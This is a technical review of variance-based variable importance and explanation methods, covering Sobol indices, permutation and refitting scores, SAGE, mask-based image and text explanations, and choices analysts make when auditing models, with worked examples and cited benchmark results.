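Suppose a tree first splits loan applicants at age 40, then splits the younger ones at an income of 30,000 and the older ones at 50,000. To predict without age for someone who earns 40,000, the algorithm sends that person down both sides of the age split. They land in two leaves, one for younger people earning over 30,000 and one for older people earning under 50,000. The algorithm does the same with the training rows and averages the outcomes of those that land in the same two leaves. These are the applicants of any age who earn between 30,000 and 50,000.

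The algorithm does this in every tree and measures the forest's new error on out-of-bag rows. The score is the rise in error divided by the outcome's variance. An older algorithm for SHAP values in tree models also follows both branches, but it averages the predictions already stored in the leaves, weighted by how many training rows took each branch. Those weights are correct only if the inputs are independent.

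The Sobol-MDA's computing time does not depend on the number of inputs, while the time for refitting grows with the square of that number. Bénard and colleagues prove that the score converges to the total index if the forest's training algorithm is slightly modified.

They first tested it on five normally distributed inputs. The outcome was $1.5X_1X_2$ if $X_3$ was positive and $X_4X_5$ if it was negative, plus noise. The correlation was 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.6 between $X_4$ and $X_5$. The forest had 300 trees and 3,000 training rows. The table gives average scores over 10 repetitions, scaled so that each would equal the total index if the inputs were independent.

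| Input | True total index | Sobol-MDA | Refitting | Breiman-Cutler | Ishwaran-Kogalur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| $X_4$ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| $X_5$ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| $X_1$ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| $X_2$ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Both permutation scores rank $X_1$ and $X_2$ too high. The ranking would be even worse with unlimited data, because the Ishwaran-Kogalur score of $X_1$ converges to 1.0. Bénard and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.29 and 1.0 to shuffled rows that fall where the forest has no training data and predicts badly.

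A harder test imitated gene data, with 1,000 rows and 200 inputs. The inputs formed five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and only one input per group affected the outcome. The Sobol-MDA ranked those five inputs highest in 90% of repetitions, compared with 33% for the Ishwaran-Kogalur version and none for the Breiman-Cutler version.

Refitting also never succeeded, although it estimates the same quantity as the Sobol-MDA. Bénard and colleagues used Williamson and colleagues' version and attribute this to its data splitting. On real data, they repeatedly dropped the lowest-scoring input and retrained the forest. Dropping inputs by their Sobol-MDA scores led to more accurate small forests on several datasets, including HIV and ozone datasets, but made no significant difference on a prostate cancer dataset.

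### Perturbing and averaging out

The Sobol-MDA works only for trees. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) lists several ways to estimate the total index that work for any model. They can be compared on the version of the hospital example in which 80% of older patients but only 20% of younger ones are emergencies.

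| Route | What the analyst does to remove age | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Trains a new model on admission type alone, which predicts 2.4 or 10.8 days | 3.2 |
| Averaging out | Averages the old model's predictions over the ages of patients with the same admission type, which also gives 2.4 or 10.8 days | 3.2 |
| Perturbing | Replaces each patient's age with that of a random patient with the same admission type | 6.4, or 3.2 after halving |

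Ordinary shuffling gives 10, the same as when age and admission type were independent. Halving it gives 5, which overstates what the model would lose without age.

The first expression in the paper's list, the variance of the outcome given the other inputs, is correct only if there is no noise. The others are equivalent if the model has learned the average outcome exactly.

Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, also treat perturbing and refitting as two ways to estimate the same quantity. They build confidence intervals for the perturbation estimate by adjusting the estimated distribution of the data in small steps until the estimated bias disappears. Their procedure needs a single estimated distribution throughout, so it does not apply directly to refitting.

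The factor of two is easy to miss. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, correct a theorem in the 2021 version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, which stated that perturbing and refitting give equal scores. They also show how perturbing is related to averaging out. If the analyst draws n replacement values for each row and averages the model's predictions over them, the rise in error is

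$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

With one draw, the score is twice the total index, and with 100 draws it is 1.01 times the index. The Sobol-CPI (conditional permutation importance) estimator multiplies the score by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of draws, to remove the excess.

Sobol-CPI draws replacement values by shuffling the errors of a regression on the other inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues do, but without first converting the inputs to a normal scale. This reproduces the right distribution if the spread of the errors doesn't depend on the other inputs. Normal inputs meet this condition, but many others don't. For example, years at the current address vary far more among older applicants than among younger ones. In such cases, an analyst can draw the values differently.

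Sobol-CPI is doubly robust, which protects against false discoveries. If an input adds no information about the outcome once the others are known, its score approaches zero as long as either the model ignores the input or the replacement values follow the right distribution. In the first case, replacing the input's values doesn't change the predictions, however badly the analyst draws them. In the second, the new rows are statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, so the average error stays the same even if the model wrongly uses the input.

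This guarantee covers only inputs whose true score is zero. Refitting lacks it because its score is the difference between the errors of two separately trained models. In a linear model with normal inputs, training on ten times as many rows reduces the bias for such an input about 100-fold with Sobol-CPI and about 10-fold with refitting. A large n gives better estimates for inputs with nonzero scores, but a small n is better at recognising useless inputs.

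Reyero Lobo and colleagues also added an artificial useless input to a breast cancer dataset and varied its correlation with the real inputs. Sobol-CPI gave it no importance at any correlation. A test that compares the model's error on each row before and after replacement identified some real inputs as important while controlling false discoveries. Tests based on widened confidence intervals did not identify any real inputs as important.

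### SAGE: dividing the accuracy

Scores that remove one input at a time give little credit to inputs that duplicate each other. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead apply Shapley's rule to the model's accuracy and call the result SAGE. The value of a group of inputs is the amount by which knowing them reduces the error, compared with always predicting the mean:

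$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[f(X)])^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])^2\big].$$

For a model that has learned the average outcome exactly, v(S) is the variance explained by the group. The SAGE values are then the Shapley effects multiplied by the output's variance. In the original hospital example, they are 4.5 for age and 9.5 for admission type. Other error measures can replace the squared error.

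SAGE differs from Shapley effects when the model is wrong. Covert and colleagues took a model of responses to a bank's marketing calls and added one to the month in the test data to simulate a change in its coding. The model became less accurate, and a sharp fall in the month's SAGE value identified the corrupted column. Shapley effects, which are shares of the variance in the predictions, could not show a loss of accuracy because they do not involve the outcomes.

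In another test, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand random groups of inputs and checked whether the groups with higher total scores predicted better. The correlations for three of the five datasets were as follows.

| Score | Bank marketing | Credit quality | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.486 |
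| Refitting without one input | 0.978 | 0.262 | −0.454 |

Refitting fails on the digits because removing one pixel out of 784 hardly affects a retrained network, so the scores are mostly noise. SAGE has almost no advantage over permutation importance here, although it takes much more computation.

Like Shapley effects, SAGE can give credit to inputs that the model does not use. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it may sometimes be desirable. But in practice their algorithm, like much SHAP software, fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Unused inputs therefore get zero, and the scores describe the model's mechanism more than the information in each input.

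### The fitted model or the relationship in the data

All the methods of obtaining the total index give the same result for a perfect model. Analysts disagree about what the scores should describe for real models, which are imperfect.

Suppose the outcome is $X_1 + X_2^2$ plus noise, with independent standard normal inputs, and the model is a linear regression. The effect of $X_2$ is the same on both sides of zero, so the regression gives $X_2$ a coefficient of zero and predicts $1 + X_1$. Both the permutation importance of $X_2$ and its total index for the predictions are therefore zero. But $X_2^2$ has a variance of 2 and $X_1$ a variance of 1, so $X_2$ accounts for two thirds of the predictable variation in the outcome.

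LOCO gives either answer, depending on the training algorithm. Leaving out $X_2$ does not raise the error of a refitted linear regression, but it raises the error of boosted trees by about 2.

Zero is the correct value for explaining how this regression makes its predictions, and two thirds is correct for explaining what predicts the outcome. Covert and colleagues similarly distinguish between the predictive power a given model gets from a group of inputs and the power the best possible model could get from them.

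Molnar and colleagues distinguish independent replacement, which is true to the model, from conditional replacement, which is true to the data. The same choice arises in filling in unknown inputs for SHAP values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this choice a source of controversy. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two real applications that neither option is right in general.

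Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote Christoph Molnar, who objects to comparing LOCO with permutation importance. He argues that permutation importance describes one model, while LOCO refits the model and so shows how the training algorithm reacts to a missing input. They accept this as a practical difference, but reply that a model used in science is only a stand-in for an unknown relationship. In their view, the analyst should first define the quantity of interest for that relationship and then treat the model's flaws as estimation error.

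This is persuasive for a researcher studying disease. The linear regression in the example is a failed estimate, and the researcher should replace it. But if a bank uses that regression to score applicants, the formula determines who gets a loan, and a better model of repayment would not explain those decisions.

The purpose also affects what to do when several models predict equally well but give different importance scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends averaging the models' predictions and computing the importance once, instead of averaging the models' separate scores. This makes sense for learning about the data, but mixing in models that the bank doesn't use can't improve an explanation of the one model it uses.

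### Should an input that adds nothing score zero?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025) propose a requirement for any importance score, which they call the minimal axiom. An input should score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other inputs are known. They exclude datasets in which one input is an exact function of the others, because every exact copy would then score zero.

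They also assume that inputs affect only the average outcome (or, for a yes-or-no outcome, its probability). An input that makes the outcome more variable without changing its average carries information, but scores based on predicting the average would miss it.

Conditional SAGE fails the requirement. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended on only one of them. They trained boosted trees on 10,000 rows and repeated this 100 times. The irrelevant input received a clearly positive SAGE value. More data would not fix this, because the Shapley formula for a proxy input gives it $0.6^2/2$, or 18% of the explained variance, even with a perfect model. The first-order index fails for the same reason. The total index meets the requirement, and so do proportional marginal effects, by the result of Herin and colleagues described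 earlier.

Permutation importance also meets it, which is more surprising. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) had concluded that the score cannot be used to test whether an input adds information beyond the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that training removes useless inputs before any shuffling. A perfect model does not depend on such an input, so shuffling it has no effect.

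They also give an example in which an input is useless alone but receives a positive score. A model predicts the result of one fair coin toss from the result of another and a record of whether the two match. The other toss alone doesn't help predict the result, but together with the record it determines it. Shuffling the other toss's results makes the model wrong half the time.

This argument holds for perfect models, but analysts work with trained models, which are imperfect. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues with two nearly identical useless inputs, a linear model learned 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other. The two terms almost cancel in real rows, but not after either input is shuffled, so both inputs receive credit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this an estimation problem, not a flaw in the score's definition, but someone with only that model and dataset still gets the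 false credit.

To find out how often this happens, Reyero Lobo and colleagues computed permutation importance on simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9, using up to 14 kinds of model, including linear regressions, forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Useless inputs generally scored close to zero. When correlation was strong, they sometimes received small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, but these were still well below the scores of useful inputs. The minimal axiom does not cover how permutation ranks the useful inputs, and Hooker and Mentch's earlier tests were less reassuring about that ranking.

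Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared the measures on bicycle rental data, using boosted trees, a forest, a neural network and a support vector model. For all four models, the methods that estimate the total index ranked the inputs similarly, although the results from refitting varied more between repetitions. The year scored close to zero on every measure that meets the axiom, but not on conditional SAGE. They concede that nobody knows whether the year is useless in these data, so they added an artificial useless input that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real inputs. Permutation importance gave this input a score of zero, but refitting often gave it a nonzero score.

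The axiom determines which inputs score zero but not how to score the rest. Verdinelli and Wasserman want correlation between inputs to have no effect on their importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues answer that this depends on the purpose, using the example of a house-price model whose inputs include the number of rooms and the floor area. An analyst who wants to know what each input adds beyond the other should discount both, because they largely repeat each other, but an analyst who wants to know which inputs are useful predictors should not. The total index applies this discount, whereas permutation importance in an additive model does not.

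The same reply applies to the axiom itself. Bénard and colleagues recommend the total index for choosing a few inputs that predict well, but Shapley effects for ranking inputs that experts will investigate further, even though these violate the axiom. A score of zero can hide useful proxies and indirect causes, as with proportional marginal effects. It can also hide an input's effect on a particular model's decisions. If a lender's overfitted model uses postcode, which adds nothing to the prediction of repayment, the axiom requires a score of zero for postcode, although changing an applicant's postcode would change the decision.

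## Variance-based explanations of images, text and single predictions

The measures described so far cover a whole population of cases. The same formulas can give a local explanation, such as why a network labelled one photograph a lynx, if the analyst changes the input distribution. The analyst randomly alters parts of that photograph instead of sampling cases from a population, then computes how much of the variation in the network's output comes from altering each part.

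Let x be the photograph and M = (M₁, …, M_d) a list of random numbers, called a mask, that sets how much of each part stays visible. The analyst studies the function

$$g(M) = f(\Phi(x, M)),$$

where Φ applies the mask to the photograph and f is the model. The inputs of g are the mask values rather than the pixels. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the analyst draws the mask values independently, so the functional ANOVA applies exactly and the variances of its pieces add up. The price is that many of the altered photographs look like nothing the model has seen in training.

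### Masking an image region by region

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, turned this idea into a practical method:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 11 × 11 regions.
2. Draw masks of 121 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each region, from a quasi-random sequence.
3. Multiply the pixels in each region by its number, so that 1 leaves the region unchanged, 0 turns it black and values in between darken it. Blurring the region by a varying amount is an alternative.
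4. Record the model's score for the class of interest, such as "lynx".
5. Replace the numbers one region at a time, as in pick-freeze sampling, and record the new scores.

Jansen's estimators then give a first-order and a total index for each region, and the total indices form a heat map over the image. With 32 rows in each table of masks, one explanation takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 queries.

Each total index is estimated from only 32 differences in score, so Fel and colleagues tested how quickly the ranking of regions becomes stable. On a coarser 7 × 7 grid, they compared each method's rankings from smaller numbers of queries with its own ranking from 10,000. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for the total indices and 0.65 for RISE, the leading black-box method of the time, which averages random masks weighted by the class score. After 7,000 queries, the correlations were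 0.97 and 0.73. Because each method was compared only with itself, the test doesn't show whether the rankings are correct.

### Regions that matter only together

In one photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears had little influence alone but mattered when an eye was visible. Fel and colleagues inferred this from the difference between a region's total and first-order indices, which measures its interactions with other regions.

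The gap does not show what kind of interaction it is. Suppose we toss a coin for each of two parts to decide whether to hide it, and the score is either 1 or 0. The table gives each part's indices under three rules for the score. The last rule simplifies an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Under this rule, hiding only "never" or only "fails" makes the sentence negative, while hiding both leaves it positive.

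| The score is 1 if | First-order index | Total index | Sign of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one part is visible | 1/3 | 2/3 | negative |
| both parts are visible | 1/3 | 2/3 | positive |
| both or neither are visible | 0 | 1 | positive |

The sign comes from adding the scores with both parts and with neither, then subtracting the two scores with only one part. It is negative for parts that can substitute for each other, such as a cat's two eyes if one is enough for the network, and positive for parts that work only together. Squaring removes the sign, so the first two rules have identical indices and the same gap of 1/3.

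Random masks still have an advantage over occlusion, an older method that hides one part of the image at a time. If either eye is enough for the model's prediction, hiding one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both eyes a score of zero. With random masks, each eye has a total index of 2/3.

### Benchmark results from 2021

Fel and colleagues used two main tests for images. The Pointing Game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. Deletion turns pixels grey in order of importance and tracks the class score, which should drop quickly if the explanation is right. The table gives results for two versions of the ResNet50 network.

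| Method | Uses the model's internals | Pointing Game, VOC photographs (higher is better) | Deletion, ImageNet photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total index | no | 89.6% | 0.121 |
| RISE | no | 86.4% | 0.127 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 90.4% | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | not tested | 0.123 |
| Image centre, or random deletion | no | 69.6% | 0.235 |

The total index beat RISE on both tests for every network, with about half as many queries. Integrated gradients did better than the total index on the three other networks in the deletion test. Grad-CAM was much faster, taking 0.015 seconds per image compared with 6.4 for the total index. Using first-order indices instead of total ones worsened the deletion score from 0.121 to 0.170, which suggests that the interactions matter.

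A third test, insertion, ranked the black-box methods in the reverse order. It starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. RISE scored 0.546 and the total index 0.370. Fel and colleagues give insertion less weight because its result depends mostly on images that are nearly blank and far from the original. But deletion also uses artificial images, so neither test shows which explanation is more accurate for ordinary photographs.

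Fel and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the Pointing Game. It scores explanations by their agreement with people, so it would penalise a correct explanation of a network that recognises boats by the water around them.

For text, they explained how a BERT language model classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A word cannot be partly removed, so they kept it if its mask value was above 0.5 and removed it otherwise. In the word-deletion test, where lower is better, the total index scored 0.662 and the best gradient method 0.682. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, did better than both, at 0.531.

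In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) kept the random masks but replaced the variance with HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence between a region's mask value and the score. HSIC can detect any change in the distribution of the scores, not just the change in their mean that a first-order index detects. The method uses the same set of masks for every region, so the number of queries no longer has to grow with the grid size. Novello and colleagues report explanations as faithful as those of earlier black-box methods, produced up to eight times faster. They also measure interactions between pairs of regions and apply the method to object detection.

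The Sobol version is still in use. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) include it in *Interpreto*, an open-source library for explaining language models that classify or generate text.

### How the mask shapes the explanation

The result of the text experiment depended on how many words the masks removed. Fel and colleagues attributed the initially worse score than occlusion's to removing half the words, which often destroys the phrase that decides the sentiment. When they removed only about 5% of the words, using the same model and sentences, the deletion score improved to 0.527, slightly better than occlusion's.

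For images, the replacement colour matters too. Multiplying a black pixel by any number leaves it black, so a region that is already black gets an index of zero. If a network recognised a black cat by its fur, the heat map would still leave the fur blank. Blurring has the same problem with smooth regions such as a clear sky.

*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) tests several methods on networks that detect manipulated faces. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered images, fills regions with the image's mean pixel value, RISE blocks them out, and the Sobol method blurs them. Differences between the resulting maps can therefore come from the type of alteration as well as from the formula. A detector may also react to the blur itself, since blurred patches can look like signs of manipulation. The paper also proposes making the alterations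 with adversarially generated samples, which are images changed to mislead the model.

The grid also affects the indices. If the score depends only on one eye and a single region covers it, that region has an index of 1. If a grid line cuts the eye in two and either half is enough, each half has a first-order index of 1/3, and an interaction appears that was absent with the coarser grid. Doubling the resolution to 22 × 22 also raises the number of queries from 3,936 to 15,552.

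Finally, a variance share does not show whether a region raises or lowers the score. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the dog may lower the score for "bicycle" and still get a high index in the explanation of that score. Fel and colleagues tried giving each total index the sign of the change in score when only that region is hidden. This improved three of the four results on the Pointing Game, whose photographs often contain several objects, but worsened the deletion score on all four networks. The sign is also unreliable for parts that can substitute for each other, because hiding one of them hardly changes the score.

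The functional ANOVA itself preserves the direction of each effect if the analyst evaluates its terms at the example instead of taking their variances. Ferrere and colleagues do this for a network that classifies handwritten digits, dividing each interaction equally among its pixels. When they explain the probability of "3" for an image of an 8, the strokes on the right, which the two digits share, raise the probability, and the strokes on the left that close the loops lower it.

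### VARSHAP: dividing the variance near one point

Tables of numbers have no natural blank value like a black pixel, so *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the example instead. Each input gets independent normal noise centred on its actual value, with a variance proportional to that input's variance in the training data. The method then divides the variance of the predictions among the inputs using Shapley's rule. It fixes known inputs at their actual values, while unknown inputs keep their noise.

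Gajewski and colleagues derive the variance from a few requirements. Adding a constant to every prediction should not change the scores, upward and downward deviations should count equally, and the contributions of independent inputs should add up. Among continuous functions of the deviation, only the square, up to a constant factor, meets these requirements. In a linear model, an input's contribution at every point is its squared coefficient times the variance of its noise.

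Shapley effects are never negative because they average the remaining variance over all the values an input can have. VARSHAP fixes the input at one value, so its shares can be negative. The original hospital example shows why, if the hospital's patients replace the noise. For a planned patient aged 65 or over, learning the age first raises the variance from 14 to 16, which counts as −2 for age. Learning it after the admission type lowers the variance from 1 to 0, which counts as 1. Age gets the average of the two, −0.5, and admission type gets 14.5. Averaging such shares over all four kinds of patient gives 4.5 for age and 9.5 for admission type, which are the Shapley effects before division by the variance.

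Gajewski and colleagues first compared VARSHAP with SHAP and LIME on two datasets of simulated patients in three groups. In the first dataset, the outcome was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$ for everyone. In the second, one group followed a different formula, but the patient whose prediction they explained was in another group, and nothing changed near that patient. SHAP's value for $X_2$ changed from positive to negative, while VARSHAP and LIME gave stable scores. Gajewski and colleagues call this a flaw in SHAP, but SHAP values explain how a prediction differs from the average, which did change. VARSHAP instead shows which inputs affect the output close to this patient.

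In another simulation, the outcome was $|X_1 + X_2|$ and a third input was irrelevant. LIME gave the irrelevant input a substantial score near the kink in this function, while SHAP and VARSHAP correctly gave it a score close to zero.

They also ranked eight versions of the three methods on data about handwritten digits, wine and Parkinson's disease. The best VARSHAP versions had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for the best SHAP version and 5.51 for the best LIME version. Most of VARSHAP's lead came from metrics of stability and simplicity. Squaring helps with simplicity because it concentrates the scores on fewer inputs. SHAP ranked first on three metrics of faithfulness to the model, but versions of LIME ranked first when the same metrics used black as the replacement value.

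The amount of noise determines what counts as "near". Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns over 30,000, and an applicant earns 100,000. With little noise, every altered version of the applicant is still approved, so the variance is zero and income gets no share of it, even though income is the only reason for the approval.

### Interactions between words in a prompt

Recent work on language models has recovered the signs of interactions. Kang and colleagues hide each word with probability one half and use a Fourier transform to write the model's output as a sum of plus-or-minus terms, one for every group of words. Ferrere and colleagues point out that this is the functional ANOVA for independent on-off inputs that are equally likely to be on or off. Random masks meet that condition, though real data rarely do. The square of each term's coefficient is the term's variance, and the coefficient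 itself keeps the sign.

A prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ groups of words, so SPEX assumes that only a few matter. It chooses masks according to an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the important groups without checking every group. This still takes about 20,000 queries for a prompt of this length.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls about tenfold by fitting boosted trees to the language model's outputs on random masks and reading the coefficients from the trees. This works because interactions among many words usually come with interactions among fewer of the same words. The appendix defines a word's "influence" as the sum of the squared coefficients of every group containing it, which is the unnormalised total index.

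Butler and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by its R² on new random masks. On average, their explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than ones that score each word or image patch separately. But the test texts are missing about half their words or sentences, so a high R² does not guarantee that an explanation accurately describes how the model handles complete text.

In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of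 "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This is consistent with the model repeating its answer to the familiar puzzle, but one example cannot confirm that explanation.

Analysts can also vary whole parts of a prompt. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) regresses a language model's answer score on the presence or absence of 17 prompt components. The components' separate effects explained 72% of the variance in the score for one model and 76% for another, after adjustment for the number of components. The rest comes from interactions and noise.

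*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) varies the fact being tested and the type of task, such as multiple choice or judging whether a statement is true. The interaction between fact and task accounted for 41% of the variance in the fully trained model's answer probabilities. Whether the model appears to have learned a fact therefore depends heavily on the type of task.

### Components inside a language model

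The same calculation can treat parts of the model as inputs. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) study GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a somewhat larger model. They divide GPT-2 small into 24 blocks and alter one block's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with the block's output for another prompt. In both cases, the index is the average squared change in the answer score, divided by twice the score's variance.

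Swapping and zeroing rank the blocks differently. On questions about facts, one early block ranked first under swapping but ninth under zeroing, and its index was 2.3 times as large under swapping. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping that block's output moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. Guo and colleagues conclude that the block carries information about the question, so wrong information does more damage than none. On a task of identifying people in a sentence, the same block was more sensitive to zeroing.

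They then kept only the two highest-ranked blocks and set the other 22 to zero. The model retained 70.0% accuracy with the two blocks chosen by swapping, compared with 57.4% with the two chosen by zeroing.

Guo and colleagues choose another prompt that resembles the original, which keeps the swapped output closer to what the model normally computes. They treat an index above 1 as a warning that the alteration was unrealistic, because a true total index cannot exceed 1. An index below 1 is weaker evidence that the alteration was realistic, since independent replacement ignored the correlation of 0.9 between the two inputs in the earlier example and still gave an index of only 0.26.

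## Auditing a model: choosing the population, the output scale and the measure

The share of variance attributed to an input depends on the model, the cases the auditor averages over, the scale of the output and the measure. Two auditors could query the same lender's model without making mistakes, and one could report that income accounts for half of the variation in credit scores while the other reports 80%.

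### Which population

In the model $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with independent inputs of equal variance, each input has a share of 0.5. In a population where the standard deviation of $X_1$ is twice as large, its variance is four times as large and its share rises to 0.8, although the model is the same.

A lender's auditor could choose as the population last year's applicants, the people in the training data or the residents of a city where the lender plans to open. Records of approved applicants are often the easiest to get, but selecting only those applicants changes how the inputs are related. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and standard normal among all applicants, and the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, their correlation among approved applicants is −0.47, because an approved applicant with a low value of one must have a high value of the other. An auditor who uses only these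 records then faces the difficulties of dependent inputs.

When the right distribution is uncertain, the auditor can check how much the results depend on it. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, do this for total indices without running the model again. They fit a regression tree to the sampled outputs, which divides the input space into boxes with at least 50 samples each, and calculate whether giving each box slightly more weight would raise or lower the index. They then give more weight to the boxes that raise it and less to the others, or the reverse, and recompute the indices as weighted averages of the existing outputs. Larger changes in weight make the estimates noisier, so they stop when the relative sampling error of any index reaches 1.5 times its original size. In a test with ten uniform inputs, this limit allowed the density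 to rise or fall by 33%, which makes some regions about twice as common as others.

The search covers every input, and the auditor examines two of the sets of weights it finds, the one that changes the indices most and the one that most changes their relative sizes. If neither set changes the indices much, the auditor can rely on them. If only the first does, the ranking is still reliable but the sizes are not. An input whose index stays near zero throughout the search is unimportant, but one whose index starts near zero and then rises needs caution.

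For $1.5X_1 + 1.25X_2 + X_3$, with independent uniform inputs, the total indices are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The largest absolute change lowered all three proportionally, while the largest relative change lowered the index of $X_1$ and raised the other two. In a simple model of atmospheric convection with six uncertain parameters, two were clearly the most influential, but their importance relative to each other was uncertain. Another parameter had almost no influence under any of the weights.

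The check can also give false reassurance. When Hart and Gremaud changed the distribution of that last parameter so that values near one end of its range were rare, all the indices appeared robust. The method limits the change in each box to the lowest density inside it. The tree had never split on this parameter, so every box included some of the rare values and the weights could hardly change. Hart and Gremaud had to split the boxes along that parameter themselves to allow larger changes.

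Reweighting also cannot represent cases missing from the sample, such as incomes higher than any in the lender's records. Most trained models take little compute to query, so an auditor can recompute the shares for each population of interest and report them side by side.

### Which output scale

Converting the output from euros to dollars leaves the shares unchanged, because it multiplies every variance by the same number. Taking a logarithm does change them. Suppose $\log Y = X_1 + X_2$, with independent standard normal inputs. Each input has a share of 0.5 for $\log Y$, with no interaction.

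For $Y$ itself, the average output given $X_1$ is $e^{1/2}e^{X_1}$, which has a variance of $e^2(e-1)$. The variance of $Y$ is $e^2(e^2-1)$, so

$$S_1 = \frac{e^2(e-1)}{e^2(e^2-1)} = \frac{1}{e+1} \approx 0.27.$$

The share of $X_2$ is also 0.27, and the remaining 0.46 is due to their interaction. Raising $X_1$ by one unit multiplies $Y$ by about 2.7, so it adds more to $Y$ when $X_2$ is high.

Classifiers raise the same problem because their output has several natural scales. Many classifiers, including logistic regression and most boosted trees, add up effects on the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and convert the sum to a probability $p$, which a user may then turn into a yes-or-no decision.

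In a hypothetical example, an insurer's model estimates the probability that a claim needs manual review. Half the claims are large, and 5% lack a document, independently of size. The model's log-odds are −1 for a small claim and 1 for a large one, and a missing document adds 8. The estimated probability is therefore 27% for a small complete claim, 73% for a large complete claim, and above 99.9% for any claim with a missing document. The insurer reviews every claim with a probability above 50%.

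| Output | Share of claim size | Share of missing document | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Probability | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Decision | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows. A missing document always adds 8 to the log-odds, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so for a large claim the same change adds only 27 percentage points. All three rows are correct. The decision or the probability is the relevant output for an auditor who wants to know what happens to claims. The log-odds are more useful for checking how the model combines its inputs, because interactions on that scale come from the model rather than from the conversion to a probability.

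### When variance is a poor summary

van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, point out that variance-based methods assume that variance is enough to describe the uncertainty in the output. Rare extreme outputs can make this a bad assumption, because variance squares every deviation.

Suppose a model predicts the yearly cost of insuring a customer. One input adds either 0 or 20 euros, equally often. The other is a hazard that affects one customer in 1,000 and adds 1,000 euros. The first input contributes a variance of 100 and the hazard 999, so the hazard accounts for 91% of the total variance. But for the 999 in 1,000 customers without the hazard, all the differences in predicted cost come from the first input.

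Distribution-based measures compare the whole distribution of the output with its distribution when one input is known. A common one is delta, which is half the average area between the two density curves:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y)\big|\,dy\right].$$

Delta is 0 if knowing the input never changes the output's distribution, and it cannot exceed 1. If we use probabilities instead of densities, delta is 0.5 for the first input in the insurance example and 0.002 for the hazard, which reverses the ranking by variance.

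Delta stays the same when the auditor applies a logarithm or any other strictly increasing function to the output, so it is the same for probabilities and log-odds. But it also does not depend on how far apart the outputs are. In the original hospital example, the four predictions are 2, 4, 6 and 12 days, and knowing either input rules out two of them. Age and admission type therefore both have a delta of 0.5, although admission type changes the predicted stay by more days on average.

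van Stein and colleagues describe delta as similar to the total index. However, like the first-order index, delta can be zero for an input that acts only through an interaction, such as one of two fair coins when the output is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Delta is also hard to estimate for models that have many inputs or take minutes to run. A related measure, PAWN, uses cumulative distributions, which are easier to estimate than densities, and an analyst can restrict it to part of the output's range.

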